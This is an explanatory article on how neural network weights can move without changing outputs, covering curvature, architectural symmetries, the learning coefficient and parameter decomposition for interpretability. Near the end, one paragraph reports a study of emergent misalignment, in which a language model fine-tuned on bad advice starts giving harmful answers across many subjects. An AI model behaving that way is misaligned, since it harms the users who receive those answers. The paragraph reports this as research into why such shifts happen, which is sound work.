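# Local and global degeneracy of neural network parameter directions, and what it shows about computation

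## Weights, directions and the search for mechanisms

A neural network computes its output using numbers called parameters or weights, which training adjusts so that the network performs some task. Most changes to the weights alter the output, but sometimes the weights can move together along a direction without altering it, and that direction is called degenerate. A direction may be degenerate on every input or only on some. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a trained network runs, have taken the second case as a clue. If changing some of the weights affects the output for one sentence but not for another, those weights may contribute to a computation that only the first sentence needs.

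### The network as one vector

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ holds all the weights. In the simplest kind of network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the output vector is a neuron. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant.

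The entries of all the network's weight matrices, placed end to end, form one long vector θ in a space with one dimension per weight. The small language model decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has 67 million such dimensions, and the trained network is a single point in that space. A parameter direction v is a vector in the same space. Moving a distance t along it turns θ into θ + tv, which can change many weights at once in fixed proportions. For example, one weight might rise by three units for every two that another falls, possibly in a different layer. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan put it to Sharkey, one of the researchers who proposed looking for the parts of an algorithm among such mixtures, that this seemed a strange place to look. Sharkey answered that researchers can't presume the right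 coordinates in advance, for weights or for activations, and have to find them.

Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a residual stream, a running sum that starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer adds its result to this sum. Attention layers contain several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from some tokens' vectors to others. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, process each token separately with neurons like those above. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1.

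### Loss, gradient and curvature

Training uses a loss L(θ), an error averaged over the data, to measure how badly the network is doing. For language models the standard error is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, and about 4.6 for a probability of 1/100.

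Cross-entropy compares the network's predictions with the data. To compare a network with an altered copy of itself, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to token y, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The KL divergence can be large even when the cross-entropy on an example doesn't change. This happens, for instance, if the correct token keeps its probability of 0.5 while the altered network shifts most of the remaining probability from one wrong token to another.

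The gradient g is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and training consists of many small steps downhill against it. Late in training the average slope is usually small in most directions, so it tells one little about which directions matter. The next term in the expansion tells more:

L(θ + tv) ≈ L(θ) + t (g·v) + ½ t² (vᵀHv)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. High curvature means that even a short step along v raises the loss substantially. Zero curvature means the loss is flat to second order, but it can still rise through higher-order terms, as a loss that grows as t⁴ does from t = 0. For a network of 67 million weights, H has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so in practice researchers estimate curvature along particular directions without constructing the full matrix.

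The Fisher matrix F describes the curvature of the KL divergence, as the Hessian does for the loss. For small t, the divergence between the model's outputs at θ and at θ + tv is roughly ½ t² (vᵀFv). There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum when t = 0. F is computed by multiplying the gradient of an output's log-probability by its own transpose, then averaging over inputs and over outputs sampled from the model's predictions. This makes vᵀFv an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, although the curvature of the loss can be. F would equal the Hessian if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies in the data.

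### Parts that do not match computations

Someone who has every weight of a language model can run it without understanding how it works. Interpretability researchers want to divide the network into parts simple enough to study one at a time, and the architecture already provides some candidates, such as neurons, attention heads and whole layers.

Researchers test a candidate mechanism by ablation. They remove a part of the network, wholly or partly, or replace its value with another, and check whether the output changes. The choice of replacement matters a good deal. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections hypothesized to carry out a given task. The usual evidence for a circuit is that the network fails at the task without it and that the circuit alone can perform the task.

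Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested two further properties that one would expect if these parts really did different jobs: that a task uses the same parts from one example to the next, and that those parts are specific to the task. They took five language models of roughly two to four billion weights and six tasks, among them addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each example they estimated how much every part contributed and kept the top tenth. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half its examples. When the parts were heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of the parts kept for each example. But these circuits were not specific to their tasks, since zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the circuits of other tasks. When the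 parts were single neurons, the circuits were specific to a task but covered a median of only 3.9 per cent of the neurons kept for each example.

So blocks look too coarse and neurons too fine. This general pattern held under two scoring methods, but the individual circuits are less reliable. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

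A large share of the weights also seems to have no effect on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A piece of a weight matrix may respond only to activations along some direction u. If the current activations h are at right angles to u, then u·h = 0 and the piece contributes nothing. The input to a ReLU neuron may also be negative, in which case the neuron outputs zero and the weights leading out of it contribute nothing.

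In current language models most of the zeros are only approximate, because designers have largely replaced the ReLU with smoother functions. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore set the smallest activations for each input to zero, and measured what share they could remove before average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell by more than 1 per cent. Inside the feed-forward layers, they could remove about 50 per cent in Google's Gemma3-1B and 74 per cent in the 27-billion-weight version. These layers hold over two-thirds of the parameters in larger models, according to Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They also trained models with a mild penalty on activations, which brought more than 99 per cent of the activations to zero with negligible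 loss on downstream tasks.

Benchmark accuracy can miss considerable shifts in a model's probabilities, because the model can still pick the same answer. "Idle" here therefore means idle only as measured by the benchmark. The numbers are also for neurons, which Li and Subramani's results suggest are the wrong units.

### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for why neurons make such poor units is superposition: a layer represents, or computes with, more features than it has dimensions, and pays for this with some interference between them. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a reference to a particular person in a text. The standard demonstration is small enough to check by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a bottleneck:

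h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector x lists the values of n features, and h has m < n entries. The matrix W compresses x into h, and its transpose expands h again. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in h. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

If a network has two dimensions for five features and every feature is always active, it represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represents four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

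A small calculation shows how features interfere in the pentagon. Suppose the columns have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones but also lowers the output for feature 1, which longer columns can partly offset. When features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, their vectors partly cancel, so each gets only 0.19 before the bias, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, the network outputs only feature 2.

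That error is bad but rare if features are sparse. Two or more features are active at once in about 8 per cent of inputs when each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, and in 26 per cent of inputs when each is absent 80 per cent of the time.

Elhage, Hume and their co-authors thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The basic effect, at least, also appears at a larger scale. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same architecture on 10,000 equally frequent features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks left out some features, but beyond a critical width every feature had its own vector. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions at every width tested.

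### From idle weights to mechanisms

In the five-feature network, W has only two rows, so standard ways of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, split it into at most two pieces. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that the natural pieces are the five columns. These columns add up to W, and when only feature 1 is active, setting the other four to zero barely changes the output.

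Such pieces are candidates for what the literature calls mechanisms, which are parts of the network's learned algorithm that can be in use on some inputs and not on others. Unlike a circuit, which is defined relative to a chosen task, a mechanism is supposed to be part of the network whatever the task. Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately keep the notion loose, but they assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. They also admit that one must first accept that mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks.

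Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The neurons involved may be spread across several layers, but on their view a single vector in parameter space implements the fact. Any change to the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing the vector entirely would make no difference on any other input.

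Weights can be removable without being free to move, as in the pentagon. While feature 1 alone is active, column 2 can shrink to zero or turn away from column 1 without changing the output. But if it turns towards column 1, output 2 rises above the ReLU's threshold even though feature 2 is inactive. Freedom to move is therefore a stricter test than removability. If a direction passes this test on some inputs but not on others, there remains the question of whether it corresponds to a separate piece of the network's computation.

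## Redundant on every input, or only on some

Whether a parameter direction is degenerate depends on how far the weights move along it, and on how large a change in the output one is prepared to ignore. Let D(x; θ′) measure how much the output on input x differs between the trained weights θ and some other weights θ′. For language models D is usually the KL divergence, and for networks that output plain numbers half the squared difference is convenient. A direction v of length 1 is degenerate on x, with tolerance ε and over distance r, if

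D(x; θ + tv) ≤ ε for all t from −r to r

A direction is globally degenerate if this condition holds on every input in the data distribution, and locally degenerate if it holds on only some of them.

D compares outputs because a training error such as cross-entropy can stay the same while the outputs change. For the same reason, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use a "behavioral loss" in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. This is the average squared difference from the original network's outputs, which is zero only if the two networks agree on the whole dataset. They consider how to choose the tolerance an open problem, and suggest basing it on the question being studied. For example, someone comparing several training runs on the same task might set it to about the variation between runs.

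*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes changes to the weights that preserve the output on all data, on a chosen subset, or only in expectation. Preserving the expectation is a much weaker condition than preserving each output. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and half its inputs are (2, 0) and half (0, 2). Exchanging w₁ and w₂ leaves the average output at w₁ + w₂ but swaps the two individual outputs. D is never negative, so changes in it cannot cancel like this, but its average can still be small despite a large change on rare inputs.

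### A network with three weights

A very small network shows most of what can go wrong:

f(x) = a·b·ReLU(x₁) + c·ReLU(x₂), with a = b = c = 1

The input is (1, 0) 99 per cent of the time and (0, 1) the other 1 per cent. The output is 1 for both inputs, and D is half the squared change in the output.

Multiplying a by a positive number t and b by 1/t doesn't change the output on any input, because only the product ab matters. The weights can therefore move any distance along the curve ab = 1 without changing the output. The tangent to this curve at the trained weights is (1, −1, 0), but moving in a straight line in that direction leaves the curve. It gives a = 1 + s and b = 1 − s, so the output on the common inputs is 1 − s² and D = s⁴/2. D is only 0.00005 at s = 0.1, but it is 0.5 at s = 1, where b is zero and the first term vanishes.

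Whether the straight direction is globally or only locally degenerate depends on the distance moved along it. With a tolerance of 0.001, it is globally degenerate over a distance of 0.25. Over a distance of 1.5, which is more than enough to take b to zero, it is only locally degenerate, because the move still makes no difference on the rare inputs but severely disrupts the network's output on the common ones.

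So a direction can be flat near the trained weights even though the network needs what lies along it. This also happens in transformers, where an attention head uses a softmax to turn scores into shares of attention. If two tokens have scores of 20 and 0, the first gets all but about two billionths of the attention, and small changes to its score barely affect the shares. Removing whatever produced that score would leave both scores at 0 and split the attention evenly. Braun and colleagues mention saturated softmaxes, like this one, as a case where gradient-based estimates go wrong.

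The curvature of D along the weight c is 1 on the rare inputs and 0 on the others, so it averages 0.01. The average curvature along the direction that raises a and b together is 1.98. By this measure c looks about 200 times less important, though the network can't handle the rare inputs without it. Setting c to zero raises D by 0.5 on each rare input but by only 0.005 on average. Anyone who applied a tolerance of 0.01 to that average would call c globally degenerate and delete the only weight that handles (0, 1).

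The same dilution occurs in real networks, according to *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), which uses curvature to detect memorised examples. The directions that matter for one such example are sharp on that example, but they differ from one example to the next. In the average over the data they merge into a background of low curvature, because one example counts for very little in a large dataset, as the rare inputs do here. Directions that many inputs share add up and stay sharp. The paper describes the idiosyncratic directions as largely cancelling, but strictly speaking nothing cancels, since the type of curvature it averages, an approximation to the Fisher matrix, is never negative.

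### Near the weights, or on part of the data

In much of the literature, "local" refers to closeness to the trained weights rather than to a subset of inputs. For example, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, test algorithms that sample weights from the neighbourhood of a minimum, and they judge those weights on all the data. In this kind of work, "global" tends to mean the whole of parameter space. Both senses can appear in one passage. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, look for vectors that are degenerate on a given input, and also require that one can ablate them to zero "rather than just being degenerate locally", where "locally" refers to the weights. Under the definition above, local degeneracy means degeneracy on some inputs but not others, and "near the trained weights" is a clearer term for the other sense.

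The two are independent. On the common inputs, c can move any distance, while the straight line through a and b is flat only near the trained weights. Both have zero curvature, which doesn't determine how far the flat region extends. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain why zero curvature makes the usual estimate of how many nearby weights are almost as good as the trained ones fail. The estimate divides by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian, and a single direction of zero curvature makes that determinant zero. Singular learning theory therefore uses a different measure, the learning coefficient.

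Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tested how far flatness near the weights extends in a toy network. They trained four hidden layers of ten neurons to square each of five inputs, used gradients at the trained weights to find one parameter direction for each input, and then moved the weights along these directions. Moving along a direction changed the output belonging to it a lot and the others only a little. The others began to change at larger distances, but still far less. This is mildly reassuring, though it is only one small network with a very regular task. Chrisman et al. suspect that gradients work this well because large models have more parameters than they need. A training method that packed computations together more tightly might remove this property.

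### Redundancy from the architecture

Some redundancy comes from the architecture and exists before training starts. Zhao and colleagues catalogue the symmetries of common architectures, meaning changes to the weights that leave the output the same on every input.

The simplest symmetry is swapping two neurons in a layer, together with the weights into and out of them. This doesn't create a degenerate direction, because the swapped network is a separate point in parameter space and the points in between generally compute something else. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, which can be arranged in 3,072 factorial orders, but these reorderings add no degenerate directions.

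ReLU neurons also have a continuous symmetry. ReLU(tz) equals t·ReLU(z) for any positive t, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t leaves the network's output unchanged. The trade between a and b is an example, because a·b·ReLU(x₁) equals a·ReLU(b·x₁) when b is positive. Every ReLU neuron contributes one such free direction. The small language model uses GELU, a smoother function that does not scale this way, so its neurons lack this freedom.

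This symmetry makes distances in parameter space somewhat arbitrary. A network with a = 100 and b = 0.01 computes the same function as the one with a = b = 1, but changing b by only 0.01 can remove its first term. The distance r in the definition therefore means little unless one also knows how large the weights are.

Where one weight matrix follows another with nothing nonlinear in between, any invertible matrix M fits between them:

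W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

Attention heads contain such pairs. One matrix extracts a vector, called the value, from another token, and a second matrix writes the result into the residual stream. The two matrices affect the head's output only through their product. The small language model has 24 heads whose values each consist of 128 numbers, so M has 16,384 entries for each head. This gives a total of 393,216 free directions, or 1.4 per cent of the 28 million weights outside the embedding matrix, which holds the vectors that encode the tokens. In the standard design, the matrices that determine where a head attends form a similar pair. But this model rotates the vectors they produce by an angle that depends on the token's position, so most choices of M would change where the head attends.

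Farrugia-Roberts's *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) studies networks with one hidden layer that use the S-shaped function tanh instead of the ReLU. For almost all settings of the weights, the only other settings that compute exactly the same function come from two known symmetries, exchanging neurons and flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights. Neither symmetry is continuous. The weights can vary continuously without changing the function only if some neuron is superfluous, for instance because two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, so that only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Randomly chosen weights would practically never meet such a condition, but trained weights might, as Farrugia-Roberts notes, because training does not choose weights at random and may favour solutions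 that need fewer neurons.

In ReLU networks, rescaling and exchanging neurons do not account for every redundancy. For example, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of zero outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, and neither operation turns one setting into the other. Zhao and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries.

### Redundancy from the data

Symmetries leave the network's output unchanged on every input, even nonsense ones. Many more directions are free if the output only has to stay the same on inputs that actually occur. Bushnaq, Mendel and their co-authors (2024) describe three structures that create these extra free directions, and they don't regard the list as complete.

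Suppose two neurons in a layer always have the same activation on the data. Any neuron in the next layer can then increase its weight on one and reduce its weight on the other by the same amount without changing its total input. In general, each linear dependence among a layer's activations gives every neuron in the next layer one direction along which its weights can move any distance without changing its input on the data. If the activations entering a layer of 3,072 neurons occupy only 767 of the 768 dimensions available, there are 3,072 such directions. Exact dependence is unlikely in a real network, but a dimension along which the activations are small has nearly the same effect. If they typically extend only 0.01 along some dimension, changing a neuron's weight on that dimension by 1 shifts its input by about 0.01.

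These weights could strongly affect the output on unfamiliar inputs with a large component along the neglected dimension. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to push them towards zero, so that components absent from the training inputs have little effect on the network's output.

Gradients can also be linearly dependent, which means that the output does not respond to some combination of a layer's results. Suppose two ReLU neurons are active on all the data, and later layers use only the sum of their outputs. Changing the weights to raise one neuron and lower the other by the same amount then has no effect until one of them falls below zero and switches off. Dependent gradients give a weaker guarantee than dependent activations, because they ensure zero curvature but higher-order terms may still change the output.

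Finally, two ReLU neurons may be on for the same inputs and off for the same inputs. The ReLU then either lets both through or blocks both, so the weights on either side of it behave like consecutive matrices. A matrix M can again be inserted between them, provided it does not change which inputs turn each neuron on. A group of k such neurons has k² free directions, as long as the weights into them are linearly independent. In a layer of 100 neurons where no two are on for the same inputs, this gives the 100 ordinary rescalings. Ten groups of ten give 1,000 free directions, and a single group of 100 gives 10,000. Attention heads that always attend to the same tokens have similar free directions.

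Bushnaq and colleagues thought such redundancy obscured the computation, so they proposed a change of coordinates called the Interaction Basis to remove it. But the conditions are easier to meet on part of the data than on all of it. In the three-weight network, the activations ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) span two dimensions over all the data but only one over the common inputs. The weight c is free on the common inputs because it acts on the missing dimension. Its local degeneracy is therefore an ordinary linear dependence between activations, which one rare input is enough to break.

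The conditions are very easy to meet on a single input. Inactive ReLUs leave some directions free, and dimensions that the activations don't occupy leave more. On one token, the activations entering a matrix W form a single vector h, and W affects the result only through the product Wh. In the small language model, a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, while Wh has only 3,072. The weights can move any distance along the remaining 99.87 per cent of directions without changing the result. On a full sequence of 512 tokens, the activations can occupy at most 512 of the 768 dimensions, so at least a third of the matrix's directions are still free. A second sequence could occupy the remaining dimensions and leave none of these directions free.

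### Counting the directions that matter

The same kind of count works for a whole network. If the network has m output numbers and N weights, the Jacobian J(x) is the m × N matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights on input x. A short step of length t along v changes the output by roughly t·J(x)v, so v is flat to first order on x if J(x)v = 0. Since J(x) has rank at most m, at least N − m independent directions are flat to first order on any one input.

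The small language model computes its scores for the next token from a final hidden state of 768 numbers, and the layers that produce this state have about 28 million weights. With the embedding matrix fixed, at most 768 independent weight directions, or one in 37,000, can affect one next-token prediction to first order. A random direction would typically have only about half a per cent of its length in the space they span.

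Nearly all directions are flat on a given input because of the network's shape, and this holds even if the weights are random. It is therefore not evidence of anything the network has learned.

To find the globally flat directions, one takes the intersection of the flat spaces of all the inputs. In the three-weight network J is (1, 1, 0) on the common inputs, where (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both flat. On the rare inputs J is (0, 0, 1), and any change to a and b is flat. The only direction in both spaces is (1, −1, 0). A more convenient way to get there is to average JᵀJ over the data, because

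vᵀE[JᵀJ]v = E[|Jv|²]

The right-hand side is an average of squares. It can be zero only if Jv is zero on every input that has a positive probability, so the null space of E[JᵀJ] contains exactly the directions that are flat on all of them. For the small network the matrix is

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **b** | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

If D is half the squared difference, this matrix is also the Hessian of the average of D at the trained weights. If D is the KL divergence, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix, which weights the outputs differently. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* gives a version of the argument for the training loss, in which the null space of the Hessian at a local minimum consists of the directions that don't change the outputs to first order.

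The rank of the stacked Jacobians counts the parameter directions that a batch of inputs can detect. The highest rank that any batch can reach is the network's functional dimension at those weights. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the weights, some finite batch reaches it. Zhao and colleagues report that two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have different functional dimensions, so functional dimension depends on the weights and not just on the function.

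In the small language model, each prediction raises the rank by at most 768. Detecting every parameter direction except the free ones in the attention heads would take at least 36,000 predictions, or about 71 full sequences. Language models are trained on far more text than that, so the huge number of directions that are free on a single input may shrink to very few over the whole dataset.

This analysis is only first-order, so it has the weakness already shown by the straight line through a and b. On the common inputs, (1, −1, 0) and c are both flat according to the Jacobian. Yet removing c entirely would leave the output on those inputs unchanged, while moving far enough along (1, −1, 0) destroys it.

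### One set of directions for all inputs

Chrisman and colleagues start from the hypothesis that models that are highly degenerate over their whole training set "likely exhibit additional subset-specific degeneracies". At first order, counting flat directions makes this close to certain for small subsets. Any direction that is flat on the whole dataset is flat on every part of it, and restricting the data to a single input adds millions more in a sizeable model. The count doesn't show whether the flat directions for different inputs are related.

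The space of flat directions can be large even if it contains none of the original parameter directions. Take a network whose only output is the sum of 1,000 weights. It has 999 independent flat directions, because raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, but changing any single weight changes the output. To describe most of the network as idle, one has to use coordinates other than the individual weights. This is always possible for a single input, and here the new coordinates would be 999 flat directions and one that isn't flat.

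A direction that is flat on one input is generally not flat on many others. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and one output, and its Jacobians on a million inputs point in unrelated directions. A fixed direction in 1,000 dimensions can be at right angles to at most 999 of them, so it is flat on less than 0.1 per cent of the data. Finding 1,000 independent directions that are each flat on 98 per cent of the inputs would therefore reveal structure in the network, because each Jacobian would typically combine only a few directions from a shared set.

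Some of this redundancy comes from the architecture alone, though. In an untrained ReLU network with zero biases, and inputs that are as likely to be positive as negative, a first-layer neuron outputs zero on about half the inputs, and small changes to its weights then have no effect. A fixed set of directions that each have no effect on half the inputs is therefore unremarkable. The interesting claim is that a network has a fixed set of directions and needs only a small fraction of them on each input.

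Methods that search for sparse sets of directions aim for this. In the small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with 9,972 subcomponents in use, each a simple piece of a single weight matrix, and found that 205 of them on average were necessary at each token. If they had been free to choose new directions for every token, 205 would be unsurprising, because 768 always suffice at first order. The result is interesting because the subcomponents for every token come from the same list of 9,972.

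The argument about right angles assumes exact flatness, but any real test has a tolerance, so a piece can count as idle just because it is small. Suppose the weight c is split into 1,000 pieces of 0.001 each. Removing any one of them lowers the output on the rare inputs by only 0.001, which is likely to fall within the tolerance, so each piece would seem unnecessary on every input. One would have to remove many of them at once to discover that together they have the full effect of c.

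## Measuring redundancy over all the data and over part of it

A count of flat directions based on gradients doesn't measure how steeply the loss rises further out along them. The learning coefficient, λ, accounts for this. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

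### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. For small ε, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore describe λ as the number of extra bits it takes to specify the weights when the permitted error halves. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly and the weights are more degenerate.

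If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to λ. If d weights each contribute a separate squared term, λ = d/2. The steepness of these terms affects only the constant c.

The loss a²b² is less simple, because its minimum consists of two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0. Within the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the weights with loss below ε form a thin cross with area

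V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

This gives λ = 1/2 again, but with m = 2. The logarithm matters at any practical tolerance. At ε = 0.0001, the cross has an area of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the strip where a² is below ε.

At the centre of the cross, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has rank 0 even though λ is 1/2. Bushnaq and colleagues note that λ equals half the rank of the Hessian only if the loss is locally a sum of squares. The loss of the three-weight network has this form if we use the product ab as a coordinate. The network has λ = 1 instead of 3/2 because moving along one of its three directions doesn't change the loss.

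Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can therefore change distances in parameter space arbitrarily without affecting λ. But λ depends on how the weights encode the function. Their example is a model with one weight, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Training should arrive at w = 1, where λ = 1/2, if f₁ generated the data, and at w = 0, where λ = 1/16, if f₂ did. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau et al. find the example contrived and suspect that real networks don't behave this way, but a low λ doesn't by itself show that a network's computation is simple.

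### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values of λ are out of reach for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by drawing random weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − ½γ·|w − w*|²)

Here n is the number of training examples, β = 1/log n, and γ sets how strongly the samples stay near w*. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the samples' average loss exceeds the loss at w*. For example, with a single weight, loss w²ᵏ and no γ term, the samples' average loss is 1/(2k·nβ), so the estimate is 1/(2k), which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

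The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the trained weights w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move down the loss gradient on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w* and random noise.

Mathematicians have worked out exact values of λ for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions, so these networks can be used to check estimates. Lau et al. report accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million weights. But Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that these comparisons used the smallest λ among all of a network's solutions, which is only a lower bound on the value at the solution tested. They computed exact values for the most degenerate solutions, where SGLD's estimates were too low, and for ordinary ones, where its estimates were accurate. They could test ordinary solutions only in networks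 of up to about 10,000 weights. In their 10-million-weight networks, the step sizes that gave SGLD an average error near zero also made a significant fraction of its runs diverge. A variant that adapts the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of settings, though it overestimated λ at ordinary solutions.

If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, the samples don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors, which tend to make it too high. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, which may well happen if training stopped before reaching a minimum. For language models there is no exact value to check the estimate against, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD can return plausible but wrong numbers without warning. Researchers therefore mostly compare estimates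 made with the same settings and rely little on the absolute numbers.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers an alternative that uses the KL divergence instead of the loss, so it can be used far from a minimum. It needs only a few samples, but it estimates the local volume rather than the exponent λ.

### Dead directions

A single number for the whole network doesn't identify which directions are degenerate. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) calls a direction dead if the Fisher curvature along it falls to zero as the weights approach a setting that fits the data exactly. If the KL divergence at a distance t from that setting grows as t²ᵏ, the curvature grows as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. A plot of curvature against t on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope 2(k − 1), so one can read off k without sampling.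 For a loss of w⁴, the slope is 2, so k = 2 and the contribution is 1/4.

A follow-up paper, *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), measures k from a single saved copy of a trained network by moving the weights outwards along a candidate direction. Dead directions can arise from a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero. Its output depends on the product of two small quantities, so for a GELU neuron k should be 2. In a transformer block where the dead direction mixed many weights, the measured value was 1.95. A scan along a single coordinate gave 1.26 because it followed the wrong direction.

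Symmetries can produce the same pattern. In the three-weight network, the divergence along the straight line that raises a and lowers b grows as the fourth power of the distance, so its slope suggests k = 2. But the divergence stays at zero along the nearby curve ab = 1, so the true contribution to λ is zero. Shirodkar tells such cases apart by the size of the curvature as well as its slope. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, the apparent dead structure consisted of symmetries of the normalisation and attention layers, whereas one trained from scratch did contain dead neurons.

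The directions that interest researchers need not be flat. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined a 14-billion-weight language model that starts giving harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about one. Along the directions involved, the difference in outputs grew with a power of 2.00 each time, the value for ordinary curvature. The same procedure returned 4.00 for an artificial quartic direction, so it would probably have detected a flat one. Taken together, the directions had about seven times as much curvature as random ones. These results are evidence against flatness as the explanation for why the model's behaviour shifts so easily.

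### A direction that one input in a million needs

All these measures average over the data. Suppose a weight w affects the loss on only a fraction p of the inputs, so that the average loss is p·w². The volume is 2√(ε/p), and λ is 1/2 for every p above zero. In theory, therefore, a direction that affects the loss on one input in a million adds as much to λ as one that affects it on every input.

At a fixed tolerance the two look completely different. With ε = 0.0001, w can move by 0.01 if p = 1 and by 10 if p is one in a million. The sampled estimate has the same weakness, because the pull towards the trained weights stops the samples from going far enough to notice a very shallow slope. For the loss p·w² the estimate works out at

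nβp / (2nβp + γ)

Lau and colleagues used n = 1,000,000 and γ = 1 for their largest linear networks. With these values, the estimate is 0.50 when p is 1 in 100, 0.30 when p is 1 in 100,000, and 0.06 when p is 1 in 1,000,000. A network with many rarely used directions can therefore look much more degenerate than it is.

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed two changes to make the theory usable on real networks. The first replaces the training loss with a behavioral loss, the average squared difference from the trained network's outputs. The trained weights are a minimum of this loss by construction, so λ is well defined even for a network that hasn't finished training.

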